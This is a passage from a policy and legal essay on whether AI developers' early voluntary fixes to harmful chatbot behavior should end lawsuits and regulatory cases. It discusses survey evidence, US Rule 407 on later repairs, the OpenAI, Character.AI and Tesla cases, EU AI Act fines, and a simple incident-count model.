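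- Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, showed some of 2,112 people an accusation that companies were exaggerating their environmental efforts. It lowered their rating of those efforts by 0.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read a neutral text, but it barely changed their support for regulation.
- *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) tested people shortly before a real referendum on a climate law. Offering them an investment in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their support for the law, and may have raised it slightly. A repeat in Britain gave similar results.

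On this evidence, one developer's early fix probably has little effect on how voters feel about AI regulation. It may have more effect on whether a particular case continues, because a claimant, a regulator and their lawyers decide that. Getty, for example, dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts. Most of the later experiments didn't test claimants, regulators or their lawyers.

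No experiment seems to have tested whether an AI developer's voluntary fix reduces support for public rules, but two surveys suggest how it might. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology firms was not significantly linked to support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in the company no longer predicted support for stronger regulation once the analysis included perceived risk. An early fix that makes AI seem safer is therefore more likely to weaken support than one that only makes the developer seem trustworthy. These findings are correlations, though, and a well-publicized fix could also alert people to a risk they hadn't known about.

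### Who becomes certain, and of what

People often value an early resolution for the certainty it brings, but a user, a developer and a rival company want to be certain of different things.

Users want to know that the behavior has stopped. The developer can stop it on its own and tell them so, but they have to take its word unless somebody else can check. Such checking depends on what developers publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government and based all 480 scores on public information, so a company that kept a promise but published nothing about it could still score badly.

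The developer wants to know what it might have to pay, but it can't be sure until a claimant signs an agreement, a regulator closes a case or a court rules. Even then, that certainty may cover only one opponent. Kentucky sued Character.AI after the company had settled with the families.

Other companies and the public want to know what the rule is, but a developer can't tell them, even if the claimant fully agrees with its new policy. The policy shows only what one company considered prudent. A court, a regulator or a legislature has to set the rule.

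The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company had weakened ChatGPT's safeguards. The next month OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts to parents if a teenager shows signs of acute distress. The controls gave parents a tool they could use, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether they restored the stricter refusals that ChatGPT gave before 2024, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. The controls also didn't settle whether OpenAI was liable. The court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, and other chatbot companies are waiting for the same answers.

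### Protecting a repair without ending the case

A developer's lawyers could object that a quick fix gives the other side evidence of fault. If the fix doesn't end the case, the developer's safest course might be to change nothing until the case is over, and more patients would be hurt in the meantime.

Rule 407 generally stops claimants in US federal courts from using a later repair to prove fault, so that defendants aren't afraid to make one. The committee notes printed with the *Rules of Evidence* add that a repair isn't really an admission. They cite an English judge who said in 1869 that the world getting wiser as it gets older doesn't mean "it was foolish before". But the committee gave more weight to encouraging repairs. The notes say the rule also covers changes in company rules, so it could protect a developer that tightens its usage policy.

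The exception for showing that a precaution was feasible applies only if the developer disputes feasibility. In the blood-thinner case, the developer could probably keep the patch out of evidence on that issue by conceding that it had been feasible all along.

The rule has gaps that matter for AI products:

- It covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. If the developer patched the chatbot in the first week and another patient was hurt in the third, that patient could use the first patch to show that the developer already knew of the danger.
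- Courts disagree about whether the measure has to be connected to the injury. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, contrasts an Ohio federal court that required a connection with a federal appeals court that considered the motive irrelevant. A scheduled upgrade that happened to remove the bad advice might be protected in one court but not in the other.
- State courts have their own versions. California's Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that the state's rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California's courts.

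The Californian judges thought that a mass producer would improve its product anyway, because leaving it unchanged would lead to more injuries and lawsuits. That seems right for a chatbot with a known fault. Each new victim would have a stronger claim than the last, since the developer had already been warned.

Evidence of a repair may not hurt a developer much. Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes two experiments with more than 1,700 mock jurors. Claimants won more often when jurors learned of a later repair. But in a case about a defective snowboard, the average award fell from $310,000 to $259,000, and jurors were more likely to hold the injured person partly responsible. These last two changes were statistically significant only in combination, and a case about a staircase didn't show the same effect. Chao suggests that a defendant who fixes a problem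 may seem less blameworthy.

A case against Tesla shows that a company can make a repair without ending the dispute. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon, a student killed in a crash involving Autopilot, sued in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Denying Motion to Strike* notes the judge's earlier observation that a Tesla recall report was likely a later measure covered by Rule 407, though she had not ruled on whether to admit it. Fortune (2025) reported that the case still reached a jury in July 2025, which was rare for Tesla, and that the jury awarded about $243 million against the company.

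Rule 407 doesn't bind regulators, but they can reward a quick repair when they set a penalty. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission considers the duration of a breach, among other factors, when it fines the provider of a general-purpose model. A developer that stops the behavior in a week can therefore expect a smaller fine than one that waits a year, though the Commission can still find that it broke the rules.

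Some developers might still delay fixes until the ruling if regulators always continue their cases after a fix. In the example, if the chance of a useful ruling is 0.5, continuing is worthwhile unless every developer waits. If the chance is 0.1, the ruling prevents only 288 incidents on average, so continuing does more harm than good if over a fifth of developers wait. Discouraging a few early fixes is therefore easier to justify when the regulator is likely to get a useful ruling.

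### Slow or inexpert adjudicators

Developers can also object that outside bodies are too slow. Delay is a strong reason to fix the product before they rule, but it also makes a ruling less useful. In the example, the other four developers would correct the fault by month 42 even without a ruling. A ruling in month 18 could therefore help for 24 months, while one in month 36 could help for only six and would prevent 360 incidents on average. If the case took about four years, as the one against Tesla did, the ruling would come after month 42 and prevent no incidents.

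Slow cases can still lead to compensation and establish facts, and some adjudicators rule much faster. The Amsterdam court banned Grok's sexualized images of people in the Netherlands about a month after Offlimits sued. A regulator could also publish the basic facts early and take longer to decide fault.

Expertise is a harder problem, because the developer usually understands its system better than any judge will. But a judge can hear expert witnesses, and some questions require little technical knowledge. The Amsterdam judge, for example, didn't have to know how Grok's safeguards worked to see that a test had got past them. A court could still impose a bad rule, such as requiring every chatbot to refuse questions about medicines.

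Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a useful ruling and a 0.2 chance of a harmful one that causes 30 extra incidents a month at each of the four other developers for 24 months. On average, the harmful ruling would add 576 incidents and reduce the benefit of waiting for a ruling from 1,440 prevented incidents to 864. The ruling would still be worth having, but its value would fall as the court did more to design the product. A court could avoid much of this risk by deciding what happened and whether the developer had taken enough care, and leaving the choice of safeguard to engineers.
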